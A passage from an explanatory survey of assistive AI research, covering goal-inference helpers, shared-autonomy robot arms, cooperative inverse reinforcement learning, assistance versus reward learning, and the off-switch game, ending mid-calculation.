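Fern and Tadepalli also looked for a kind of assistance in which a simple method provably works well. They assumed that the person is competent alone, always accepts a suggestion that suits the goal, and loses nothing by ignoring one that doesn't. They call this a *helper-action MDP*. Opening a door for somebody and offering a shortcut to a folder are both examples. Each accepted suggestion earns a reward of 1. An assistant that knew the goal would have every suggestion accepted, so the regret of any other assistant is the number of its suggestions that the person rejects.

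Optimal planning is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a short-sighted rule does well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still possible, with their initial probabilities. At each step it suggests the action that suits the goals with the largest combined probability, without considering what it might learn.

Suppose the remaining goals have total probability M, and the suggestion suits goals with total probability p. If the person rejects it and does something else, the assistant can rule out every goal the suggestion suited, because a person with one of those goals would have accepted. That leaves at most M − p. The action the person took must also suit every goal that remains. No action suits goals with total probability greater than p, or the assistant would have suggested it, so at most p remains. The smaller of p and M − p is never more than M/2, so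 each rejection at least halves the remaining probability.

After n rejections, at most 2⁻ⁿ is left. The true goal g is never ruled out, so its initial probability P(g) is part of what remains:

P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore n ≤ log₂(1/P(g))

Averaging over the goals gives

expected rejections ≤ Σ_g P(g) · log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Fern and Tadepalli find the result satisfying because even a person who communicated the goal as efficiently as possible would have to convey that much information. The formula doesn't include the length of the task, so the bound on rejected suggestions is the same whether the person walks through ten doors or a hundred.

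For eight equally likely goals the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3, so the person rejects at most three suggestions. If one goal has probability 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each, the bound on the average is

0.93 × log₂(1/0.93) + 7 × 0.01 × log₂(100) = 0.10 + 0.46 ≈ 0.56

The true average in the second case is even lower. Every suggestion suits the likely goal while that goal remains possible, so rejections can happen only in the 7% of tasks where the person has a different goal. Each of those tasks has at most three rejections, so the average is at most 0.21.

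The assistant needs good initial probabilities to get the lower figure. If they are wrong, the bound rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed distribution is from the true one. An assistant that treats all eight goals as equally likely is still rejected at most three times in any task, whatever the true distribution. No method can do much better in every case. Fern and Tadepalli describe a task that forks in two at every step, where any assistant guesses wrong half the time. With eight goals, it averages at least 1.5 rejections. They left open whether the gap between 1.5 and 3 can be closed.

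Always suggesting the likeliest action, without considering what the assistant might learn, is optimal if the person has only one acceptable action in each situation. The person will take that action whatever the assistant suggests, so the assistant learns the same amount whether its suggestion is right or wrong. When several actions are acceptable, a suggestion can influence which one the person takes, and so what the assistant learns. On one small map of rooms, Fern and Tadepalli show a plan that leads to at most one rejection for any goal, whereas starting with the door on the right could lead to two.

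The guarantee depends heavily on the person always accepting suitable help. If they overlook an open door, or prefer another route of the same length, the assistant permanently rules out their true goal. Fern and colleagues therefore used ordinary Bayesian updating in the assistants they tested on people, so an unexpected action lowers a goal's probability without necessarily reducing it to zero.

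### Starting from a near-rational person

An assistant has no record of a new user's behaviour. It could count how often the user takes each action in each situation for each goal, but it would be of little use until it had many counts. Fern and colleagues therefore take the initial probabilities from the Boltzmann formula, valuing each action as if the user were working alone.

The assistant treats those probabilities as if they came from earlier observations. Suppose two routes to the gold are equally short, so the formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If the designer gives this first guess the weight of ten observations, the assistant starts as if it had seen the person take each route five times. If the person then takes the left route on each of the next ten trips, the estimate for that route becomes (5 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.75. A larger starting weight would make the estimate change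 more slowly.

The assistant makes these updates between tasks, because it can't be sure which goal an action served until the person has reached that goal. During a task, it updates only the probabilities of the goals.

The assistant chose each action either with QMDP or by simulating the person finishing the task alone after one helpful act. The second method had earlier proved less hesitant. Neither method accounts for the value of gathering information, but Fern and colleagues expected this to matter little, because people pursuing a goal often reveal it quickly even when the assistant does nothing.

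### Doors

They tested this in two computer games with twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University. In the first game, the player starts in the middle of a grid of 49 squares and has to fetch an item such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, and a door closes after one step. After each of the player's actions, the assistant can open a door, which saves the player an action if it is the right one. There is no penalty for opening a wrong door, so this assistant never has a reason to wait.

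| Assistant | Reduction in the player's actions |
|---|---|
| Opens doors at random | 25% |
| QMDP, using the first-guess human model | 51% |
| Simulates the player finishing alone, using the updated model | 55% |
| Knows the goal | 78% |

Even an assistant that knows the goal can't save 100% of the player's actions, because the player always opens the first door. The better of the two real assistants achieved about 70% of the possible saving. This measure somewhat understates both assistants' savings, because Fern and colleagues compared against the fewest actions an unassisted player could need, and real players sometimes took longer routes. In a survey, players said they liked that the assistant tolerated these longer routes.

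Some players kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. The first group violates the assumption behind the entropy bound, but the assistant can learn their habits from one task to the next. Fern and colleagues suggest that the small lead of 55% over 51% comes from updating the human model, although the two assistants also scored actions differently.

Fern and colleagues tested whether the assistant would do better by planning further ahead, but only with simulated players whose behaviour they modelled on that of the real ones. The assistant simulated two or three steps ahead, with one or two random samples of what might happen at each step.

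| Planning | Doors: actions saved | Doors: seconds per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 54.3% | 0.031 | 63.8% | 0.013 |
| 2 steps, 1 sample | 58.8% | 0.097 | 62.8% | 0.054 |
| 2 steps, 2 samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.190 |
| 3 steps, 1 sample | 60.0% | 0.384 | 62.6% | 0.170 |
| 3 steps, 2 samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 0.995 |

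With doors, the deepest search saved another eight percentage points but took more than 80 times as long, and its 2.6 seconds is too slow for someone about to open a door. The gain may also be overstated, because the planner modeled the simulated players with the exact policy that generated them. Fern and colleagues say in the 2007 paper that it remains to be seen whether real users would benefit.

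### Ingredients and folders

The second game was set in a kitchen with eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The player can fetch the ingredients in any order but has to mix them before heating. The assistant can open shelves, fetch, mix, heat and bake, and can take several of these actions before handing back the turn. Fern and colleagues did not let it pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody can undo that.

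Players cannot ignore this assistant, so the entropy bound doesn't apply. Unhelpful actions now have a downside, and the assistant can hesitate. The hesitant QMDP assistant reduced the players' actions by 54%, from 3,175 to 1,458, and the one that planned as if it would help only once reduced them by 64%, from 3,188 to 1,175. Both used the first-guess human model, so the difference comes from how they scored actions. Results varied a lot, with reported spreads of 10 and 15 percentage points. Fern and colleagues give no figure for an assistant that knew the dish, so it isn't clear how many more actions either could have saved.

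Searching deeper did not significantly improve results in the kitchen, as the table shows. Fern and colleagues estimated that this game has about 140,000 states, already too many for them to solve it exactly or to relearn the human model after every task.

The third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file, made during real computer work in a hierarchy of 226 folders. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, in *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration*, had already built a program to predict which folder a user wants. It suggests three folders and opens the first, so the user needs no clicks if the first is right and one click if either of the others is. But it predicts only once per request and considers only folders the user has visited before and the folders that contain them.

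Fern and colleagues changed both of these things. Their assistant revises its suggestions after each click, since a user who ignores all three has given evidence about the destination. It also gives every folder some probability:

P(f) = μ · P_old(f) + (1 − μ) / 226

Here P_old is the prediction of the earlier program, and μ is the fraction of past requests that went to a folder the user had visited before. Early in a project μ is low, so new folders get a reasonable share of the probability. The table gives the average number of clicks per request.

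| Folders considered | Predict once | Predict again after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Visited before, and the folders that contain them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All 226 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The two changes together saved 0.14 clicks, more than the 0.03 and 0.05 they saved separately. That makes sense, because new predictions can't help a user whose destination isn't on the list. Windows' own suggestions took 2.6 clicks on average, so about nine tenths of the total saving came from the earlier program, which made one good prediction. Bao and Dietterich's *FolderPredictor* likewise reports that their program halved the number of clicks.

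The test used simulated users who accepted any suggestion that shortened their path and otherwise took the best route, so it doesn't show how often real people would notice a revised suggestion. Considering every folder also had a drawback in an earlier version of the assistant. That version lacked the earlier program's knowledge of the user's current task, and although it never needed more than six clicks, its first suggestion was right less often.

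### A fixed list and an unsuspecting person

All three assistants received the list of goals in advance. Folders are easy to list, but a cook may try a new recipe, like the omelette in the earlier example. Fern and colleagues didn't see how to learn new goals from observation, because the assistant never sees a goal directly. Their method also solves or simulates a separate problem for each goal, which is impractical for a set of goals as large as the one in the Minecraft work described later. In 2026, Ghose and colleagues still gave their robot a finite list of goals.

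The model also assumes that the person keeps the same goal and knows where everything is. Fern and colleagues describe a cook who has taken out the vegetables for a salad, notices how cold it is outside and decides to make something else. The assistant would be slow to recognize the change, because the earlier actions still count as evidence for salad. The cook may also open one cupboard after another to find the flour. The assistant, which knows where the flour is, would try to infer which dish requires opening all those cupboards.

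The person in this model also acts as if the assistant weren't there, or at least weren't drawing conclusions. Fern and Tadepalli acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object mainly to this assumption, because a hidden-goal MDP treats the person as part of the environment and so cannot represent a person's reasons for teaching the assistant.

In the door game, suppose the gold is due north and the wood is to the north-east. A player who wants the wood can start by going north or east, and both routes are equally short. If the player goes east, the assistant can start opening the right doors sooner, because a player who wanted the gold would go north. A player who understood this would go east. The first-guess human model gives each direction a probability of one half, because it ignores what the assistant might learn. After enough games the assistant would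 learn that this player usually goes east, but it would treat this as a fixed habit and predict the same move even if the assistant stopped opening doors.

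## Steering a robot arm: predicting one goal against helping with several

In the door game, opening the wrong door did the player no harm, but on a robot arm, unwanted help pushes the hand off course because the person and the machine move it together. Engineers call this joint control *shared autonomy*. People need the help because a joystick usually has fewer directions of movement than the arm it controls. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had people steer an arm with two kinds of help, one aimed at a single predicted goal and the other at all the possible goals together.

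### Blending toward one predicted goal

In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave the single-goal approach a general form, which they called policy blending. The robot predicts the user's goal, works out how it would move toward that goal by itself, and mixes this motion with the user's command:

motion = (1 − α) · user's command + α · robot's command for the likeliest goal

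When α is 0 the user steers alone, and when it is 1 the robot does. Designers usually make α rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction.

The baseline in the 2015 study measures confidence by distance, as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest grasp point on an object and D is a cut-off. If D were 20 cm, the user would get no help until the hand was within 20 cm of a grasp point, and at 5 cm the confidence would be 0.75. Another measure is the probability of the most likely goal. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) criticises both, because distance ignores the history of the user's input, and the most likely goal on the list can seem much more likely than the rest and still be wrong.

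### One control cycle

Javdani and colleagues instead choose the motion with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. Suppose a mug is 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead from the robot's hand, and a bottle is 45 degrees to the right. Both are equally likely to be the user's goal, and the user pushes the joystick left.

The system first updates the goal probabilities with the maximum-entropy model from the taxi study, in which an input's probability falls exponentially with the cost it adds. If the push adds 0.2 units of cost for someone who wants the mug and 1.6 for someone who wants the bottle, the person who wants the mug is about four times (e^1.4) as likely to make it. The mug's probability rises to 0.8 and the bottle's falls to 0.2.

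Each object also has a value function, V_g(x), which is the remaining cost when the hand is at x and the goal is g. In the study, cost accumulated at a constant rate until the hand was near the object, so far from the objects, V_g is roughly proportional to distance, and moving straight toward an object reduces its V_g fastest. Most objects can be grasped in several ways (the paper shows a ball with 16), so V_g uses whichever grasp has the lowest remaining cost from the current position.

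The arm then looks for the motion *a* that minimises

‖a − u‖² + Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x + a)

Here u is the motion the joystick commands and b(g) is the probability of each goal. The first term penalises departures from the user's command. For a small step far from the objects, the solution is approximately

a = u + k · Σ_g b(g) · e_g

where e_g is an arrow of length 1 pointing at object g, and k sets the strength of the help. If the joystick commands 1 cm to the left and k is 1 cm, the two weighted arrows add 0.42 cm to the left and 0.71 cm forward. The hand moves 1.42 cm left and 0.71 cm forward, and the cycle starts again from there. As one object comes to dominate, the arm also turns the hand to grasp it.

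The forward part doesn't depend on the probabilities, because both objects are ahead. With a tie, the sideways parts cancel, but the arm still helps at 71% of full strength. If the objects were only 10 degrees to either side, it would help at 98%. Once the hand is directly between them, no movement brings it closer to both, so if the probabilities are still tied, the help drops to zero and the joystick command passes through unchanged. At that position, help grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, much as it does in blending.

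Averaging over goals in this way is the QMDP shortcut. It still needs an assumption about who will finish the task. Javdani and colleagues consider either predicting the user's future inputs for each goal or assuming that the robot finishes alone. They chose the second because it is quick to compute and doesn't rely on an accurate model of the user. Their system therefore uses its user model only to interpret the user's past inputs.

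### When the arm's own motion counts as evidence

The taxi model could compare destinations using only the car's starting point and current position, because the driver had made every turn. Other researchers have used the same simplification to predict the goals of people steering robots. This simplification fails when the robot is helping, because the robot causes some of the movement.

Suppose the mug and the bottle are equally likely goals on opposite sides of the hand, as far away as the stadium and the airport were in the taxi example. If the arm moves 1 unit toward the mug while the user leaves the joystick alone, the taxi formula raises the mug's probability to 0.88, as it did for the stadium. The robot then helps more strongly with the mug, and another unit of movement raises the probability to 0.98.

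Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the user's inputs:

P(inputs | g) = Π_t π_H(u_t | x_t, g)

The position x_t affects the probabilities only as the place where the user made each input. In one illustrated trial, the arm moved while the user gave no input, and the probabilities stayed the same.

Some newer systems are still exposed to the error. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use a camera on the robot's wrist to find the objects a user might want, then blend the user's commands with motion toward the object with the highest confidence score. The score weights agreement with the joystick at 0.3 and the arm's closeness to the object at 0.7. If the user lets go, the arm's own approach to an object raises that object's score. The robot's share of control never exceeds 80%, so the user can still correct it.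 The study had 18 participants. The other assisted method in the study estimated intent the same way, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the feedback does.

### Grasping objects from a table

Ten people with robotics experience used blending and hindsight optimisation to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. One joystick moved the robot's hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed the fingers. After some practice, each person grasped each object once with each method. Half used blending first. Both methods predicted goals in the same way.

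Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster than blending (p = 0.006) and needed significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). Its advantage was largest on trials that had taken a long time with blending. Part of that pattern is a statistical artefact, because a blending trial that is slow by chance also produces a large difference. Each method had two failed grasps, which the users repeated and the researchers excluded from the results.

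People nevertheless felt more in control with blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 on average and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When asked to compare the two on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real preference. One user had learned to work faster with hindsight optimisation but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own." *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) says earlier work found that users prefer arbitration to hindsight optimisation, which is a firmer conclusion than this ten-person study can support.

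The joystick recordings suggest why opinions differed. One user who liked hindsight optimisation let the arm move mostly on its own and made only small corrections. This user gave no input at all in one direction, where the arm was already moving toward all three objects. Users who preferred blending often steered against the arm's motion. For one of them, the researchers calculated how the arm would have moved if it had been given the user's goal, and the user's input sometimes opposed that motion too. Better goal prediction would not have resolved this conflict, because the user apparently wanted to reach the same object in a different way.

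Hindsight optimisation also starts helping earlier, from the starting position, while this version of blending waits until the hand is near an object. A third system that helped with the most likely object from the start would have shown how much of the gain came from considering several goals and how much from helping earlier.

### Bites of food and gift boxes

The longer 2018 journal paper on hindsight optimisation adds two more studies. For the first, the researchers recruited 23 people to pick up bites of food with a robot arm. They compared hindsight optimisation and blending with two extremes, unassisted steering and a fully autonomous robot that ignored which bite the user wanted. They measured success, time, joystick input and how often users had to switch modes (change what the joystick controls). They also asked users to rank the methods.

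The single-goal method assisted only 31% of the time on average. Bites on a plate are close together, so steering toward one looks much like steering toward its neighbour until late in the movement. Hindsight optimisation can help during that early stretch, since lowering the fork toward the plate is useful for every bite. Across the article's studies of people steering an arm, users reached goals faster and with less input under hindsight optimisation than when the system predicted a single goal first. The feeding study has the same limitation as the grasping study, because the two methods differed in when they helped as well as in how many goals they considered.

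In the other study, the robot acted on its own rather than under the person's control. It worked beside a person wrapping gift boxes and had its own task to do on each box, but the two could not work on the same box at once. The person's next box was the hidden goal, which the robot needed to avoid.

A made-up example shows why the whole distribution is useful. Suppose three boxes remain, and the person will reach for them next with probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. A robot that avoids only the most likely box may choose the second, where it would get in the person's way 40% of the time. A robot that minimises expected conflict chooses the third and gets in the way 15% of the time.

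People spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often when it used hindsight optimisation than when it used predict-then-act. The results for total time were mixed. Unlike in the arm studies, users got these benefits without giving up control of their own movements.

### Speed and the feeling of control

The grasping result surprised Javdani and colleagues because earlier studies had found that users were happier with faster systems, even when they lost some control. They knew of one exception, a study of people with spinal cord injuries, but the two methods it compared, manual control and full autonomy, had taken about the same time. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports that those participants used both methods over three weeks. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the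 end was higher for manual control.

Collier and colleagues then tested the loss of control directly by having 24 participants steer an arm toward an object while the robot's share of control varied between 0 and 100%. Performance improved as the robot's share grew, but participants reported a weaker *sense of agency*, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. The robot had the correct target, so wrong guesses can't explain why participants felt less agency.

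Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the right amount of help depends on the situation and the person. Collier and colleagues summarise the trends in that study as showing that preferences for assertive help varied with how accurately the robot predicted the goal and how difficult the task seemed.

An assistant that measures its success only by time therefore ignores how much the user steers, which many users care about. How much a person wants to steer is part of their objective, and it is hidden just as their choice of object is. The hindsight method can account for this preference through its penalty for departing from the joystick command. Raising that penalty lowers k, which gives the user more control and less help. But the 2015 study used the same penalty for everyone, and Javdani and colleagues suggest learning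 a cost function for each user.

The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* acts only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and then it contributes just 10% of the motion. In a study with 12 people, tasks took about as long as they did without assistance, but users spent less of that time on the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred this system to the three alternatives, and the other preferred to steer without assistance. A competing system, which took over once it had chosen a goal, annoyed people by repeatedly choosing the wrong one.

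### How recent systems use the probabilities

Several systems from 2026 keep the whole distribution over goals but still reduce their help when the goal is unclear. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) computes a motion for each goal, averages the motions, weighted by probability, and blends the average with the user's command according to its confidence in the goal. In the mug and bottle example, the average would correctly point forward when the two goals were equally likely, but low confidence would reduce its weight in the blend.

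Averaging motions can also cause a collision. If the best route to one goal passes to the left of an obstacle and the best route to another passes to the right, the average may lead straight into it. Minimising expected cost avoids this in principle, because hitting the obstacle has a high cost under either goal.

*Assistron* (2026) starts from a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot motions. The model may propose several quite different motions for the same scene. Blending one of them with the user's command can fail when the two conflict, so the system favours the proposals that agree with the command. On a single task, putting a grape in a drawer, this gave more consistent help than ordinary blending. The system can keep several possibilities open without listing the user's goals.

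The system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* feeds all the goal probabilities into a neural network that sets the robot's share of control. Twelve people used it to move a cursor to targets among obstacles. The robot's share averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the target became clear. Users reached 98.3% of targets in an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 72.1% and 8.4 seconds without help. The interface also showed which target the system had inferred and how much it was helping, which the researchers think explains much of the users' satisfaction.

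These results don't show that the gain came from planning for several goals, because a planner given only the most likely goal might have done nearly as well. When the researchers replaced the inferred probabilities with equal ones, completion time rose from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds, which shows only that inferring the goal helped. The paper also presents a formula as the advantage over single-goal assistance, but the formula as written compares the system with one that knows the true goal. It therefore measures how much performance is still lost to uncertainty about the goal.

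*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the two approaches on a physical arm. Twenty people picked items out of a container holding six possible targets. The new method infers the target from the person's eye movements and steering. One baseline pulls the arm toward all the items, weighted by distance. The other is given the target in advance but helps only when the hand gets close to it.

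| Method | Seconds per item | Path length | "I felt I was in control" (1–7) | "The robot understood my intentions" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred probabilities | 4.4 | 0.47 m | 5.65 | 6.35 |
| Target given in advance, help only nearby | 11.2 | 0.84 m | 5.80 | 6.10 |
| All items, weighted by distance | 24.7 | 2.37 m | 3.10 | 3.00 |

Helping with several items went badly when the weights did not depend on what the user was trying to do. The items were close together, so the arm often pulled toward an item next to the right one. Users rated the two better methods similarly even though one took more than twice as long, which is further evidence that users are not always more satisfied with a faster method.

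The new method also uses its probabilities differently from hindsight optimisation. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that H is 1 when all six items are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Leaving aside speed limits and obstacles, the arm aims for

H · (position the user commands) + (1 − H) · (average item position, weighted by probability)

When all six items are equally likely, the arm gives no help, even though moving toward the container would be useful for every item. If two items are tied and the other four are ruled out, H is 0.39, so the robot's weight is 61%, directed at the midpoint between the two. With 90% of the probability on one item and the rest spread evenly, the robot's weight is only a little higher, at 73%. The method uses the average position because it minimises squared distance, so during a tie the arm would pull the hand back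 toward the midpoint as the user tried to leave it. Hindsight optimisation with costs proportional to distance would leave the user free to choose.

Such ties probably didn't last long in the experiment, since the system reached 90% confidence after an average of 2.6 seconds. The study still doesn't show whether it's better to help with one goal or several, because only the new method used eye movements, and neither baseline helped from the start with the item inferred to be most likely.

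Like the model of Fern and colleagues, the 2015 model assumes that people act as if they had no help. But the user who stopped pushing in one direction had learned that the arm would make that part of the movement. A system that assumes unassisted steering could mistake the missing push for evidence about the goal. Javdani and colleagues hoped to drop this assumption by modelling the interaction as a game, in which the user's choices can depend on what the robot does.

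## The assistance game: learning the reward while helping

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined an assistance game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. A human and a robot act in the same world, and the game starts with a randomly drawn state and objective θ. Only the human sees θ, but both know how likely each θ was before the draw. At every step, both see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

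The robot's policy can depend on every past state and action, but not on past rewards, so it has to learn θ from what the person does. If it could observe its reward after each step, it might soon work out θ from the rewards alone.

The robot maximises the human's reward without adopting the human's tastes. If a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot in this game would make it for them, whereas a robot that copied the person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

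Both players get more reward when the robot acts on a better estimate of θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although no rule requires either. The best strategies therefore include asking and teaching whenever these increase expected reward overall, whereas those in a hidden-goal MDP don't include teaching. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, presents CIRL, which has one person and one robot, as the base case of a wider class of *assistance games*.

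### One planner for two players

Solving the game means finding the pair of policies that together earn the most reward. When several agents share a reward but see different things, this is usually harder than solving a POMDP, because each agent has to allow for everything the others may have seen, and those private histories grow with every step. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

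CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, and it never changes. An imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see, except θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. In the door game, where the gold lay due north and the wood to the north-east, the rule could be "go north for gold and east for wood". The human applies the rule to the true goal and moves. The coordinator sees the move and updates the probability of each θ.

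The coordinator is a single agent facing an ordinary POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any pair of policies in the game has an equivalent in this POMDP with the same expected reward. It follows that in some optimal pair, the robot acts only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human acts only on those two things and θ itself.

With four directions and eight possible items, the coordinator still has 4⁸ = 65,536 rules to choose from for the human's next move alone. The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. In a related problem, where a robot helps a person who is still finding out which option is best, Hadfield-Menell reports that a person who uses actions purely as a code can achieve optimal learning,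 but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions differently.

Designers can rarely choose the person's strategy, so they usually assume one. Once π_H is fixed, only the robot has decisions left to make, and finding its best response becomes a single-agent POMDP, as in the kitchen. The hidden state is again (s, θ), and the robot now observes the person's action, whose probability is given by π_H. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same step to a small cooking task, with the robot as the agent and the human as part of the environment. The fixed model lets the robot plan, but it can't show whether the person would do better by acting differently.

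### Demonstrating in order to teach

A person would often do better, as the earlier example with paperclips and staples shows. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

A person who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so this person makes two staples. The robot assumes the person is acting as if alone, so it concludes only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person.

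If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

The same calculation shows when the person should make one of each. Doing so leads to a total reward of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. It is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same range in the game's optimal equilibrium. Demonstrating as if alone is therefore not the person's best response to a robot that expects them to do so.

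Their theorem states only that such games exist, and the average gain in this one is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, teaching adds about 0.27 to an average total of 69, because most people's preferences are strong enough for the robot to choose correctly without it. A robot that takes every action at face value is also limited in what it can learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every optimal action for one goal is also optimal for another, seeing such an action can't make the robot certain of the first goal. This is one reason for people to choose actions as signals, as they do in the block-building work described later.

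Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the effect of teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. Each square's reward depended on its closeness to 3 or 10 landmarks. Both players knew where the landmarks were, but only the person knew their weights in the reward, some of which could be negative. The robot estimated the weights with the maximum-entropy method from the taxi study.

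One simulated person simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the route τ that maximised

reward(τ) − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the route's total for each feature, and φ_θ is the average totals the robot would expect from a person with the true weights. The constant η sets how much reward the person will give up to teach. The formula suits this robot because the robot looks for weights that reproduce the totals it has seen.

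In one example with two areas of high reward, the first person went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The second person visited both. Over 500 random sets of weights, the robot's regret, measured against a robot that knew the true weights, was significantly lower after the teaching demonstrations than after the first kind. Its estimates of the weights and of the person's behaviour were better too.

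The robot did best when it assumed the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. Similarly, the kitchen helper learned from chopping only when β was neither zero nor very large.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would draw its conclusions, so the experiment shows how much teaching could help, but not how well people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to start teaching. A system that assumes these users act as if they were alone would then model them incorrectly.

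### Acting before the answer arrives

In both examples, the robot learns first and acts afterwards. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues against this separation. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

*Reward learning* here means a system with two modules. The first interacts with the person to estimate the reward function, and the second maximises reward according to that estimate. The estimate can be a distribution over reward functions, so a reward learner isn't necessarily overconfident. An *assistant* here means a system with a single policy that both learns and acts. Reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication takes place in a first phase and the robot can't learn anything more in the second.

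In one of their kitchen examples, a robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever the person plans to cook. When it sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch the person bake a whole pie and help the next time, but the assistant helps while this pie is being made.

The second example is about which questions to ask. A household robot whose first module only tries to learn the reward function might ask when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour the owner would paint the house, and where the owner would want to hide if Martians landed. All three answers are informative about θ. But only the module that plans actions would take into account how likely Martians are to land, and that module doesn't influence which questions the robot asks.

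A robot assistant can judge a question by how much the answer would improve what it does. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot will ever paint the house, and that knowing the right colour would then save 100 minutes of repainting. Asking about the colour now would save an average of 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. That is probably less than the time it takes to answer, so the robot can wait to ask until somebody buys paint.

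In the third example, Alice is at the office and the robot has to bake her a pie. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. Suppose she will be home in an hour, the crust takes 40 minutes and the filling takes 10. The assistant has the pie ready for the oven about 10 minutes after she arrives. A reward learner that waits for her answer before doing anything has it ready 50 minutes after she arrives. If it guesses the filling instead, it has a one in three chance of being right.

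To make this plan, the robot has to predict that an answer will come and prepare a different response to each possible answer. It doesn't need to know what the answer will be or which answer is most likely.

People often suggested to Shah that a system could alternate between ten steps of learning and ten of acting. He and his co-authors concluded that this doesn't work, because the learning and acting modules still plan separately. While the acting module is in control, it treats its current estimate as final. It might make the crust and then fill it with apples without asking, for the same reason that the mean-reward planner in the earlier kitchen example assigned no value to asking.

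This comparison is between ideal agents. Shah says that the paper uses mathematics to examine whether the optimal behaviour is what people want, leaving aside how to achieve it, which would take far too much computation for most real tasks. The comparison also concerns how a system behaves, not how engineers train it. In principle, they could use human feedback to train either kind of behaviour.

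### When it pays to let the person decide

An assistant that is unsure of the objective also has a reason to let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to one decision by a robot considering an action with value U to the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the person allow it or press the off switch.

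Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

A person who knows which case is true will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better by 4.8, the expected loss that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information, as the answer to a question would.

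Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whichever case is true. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

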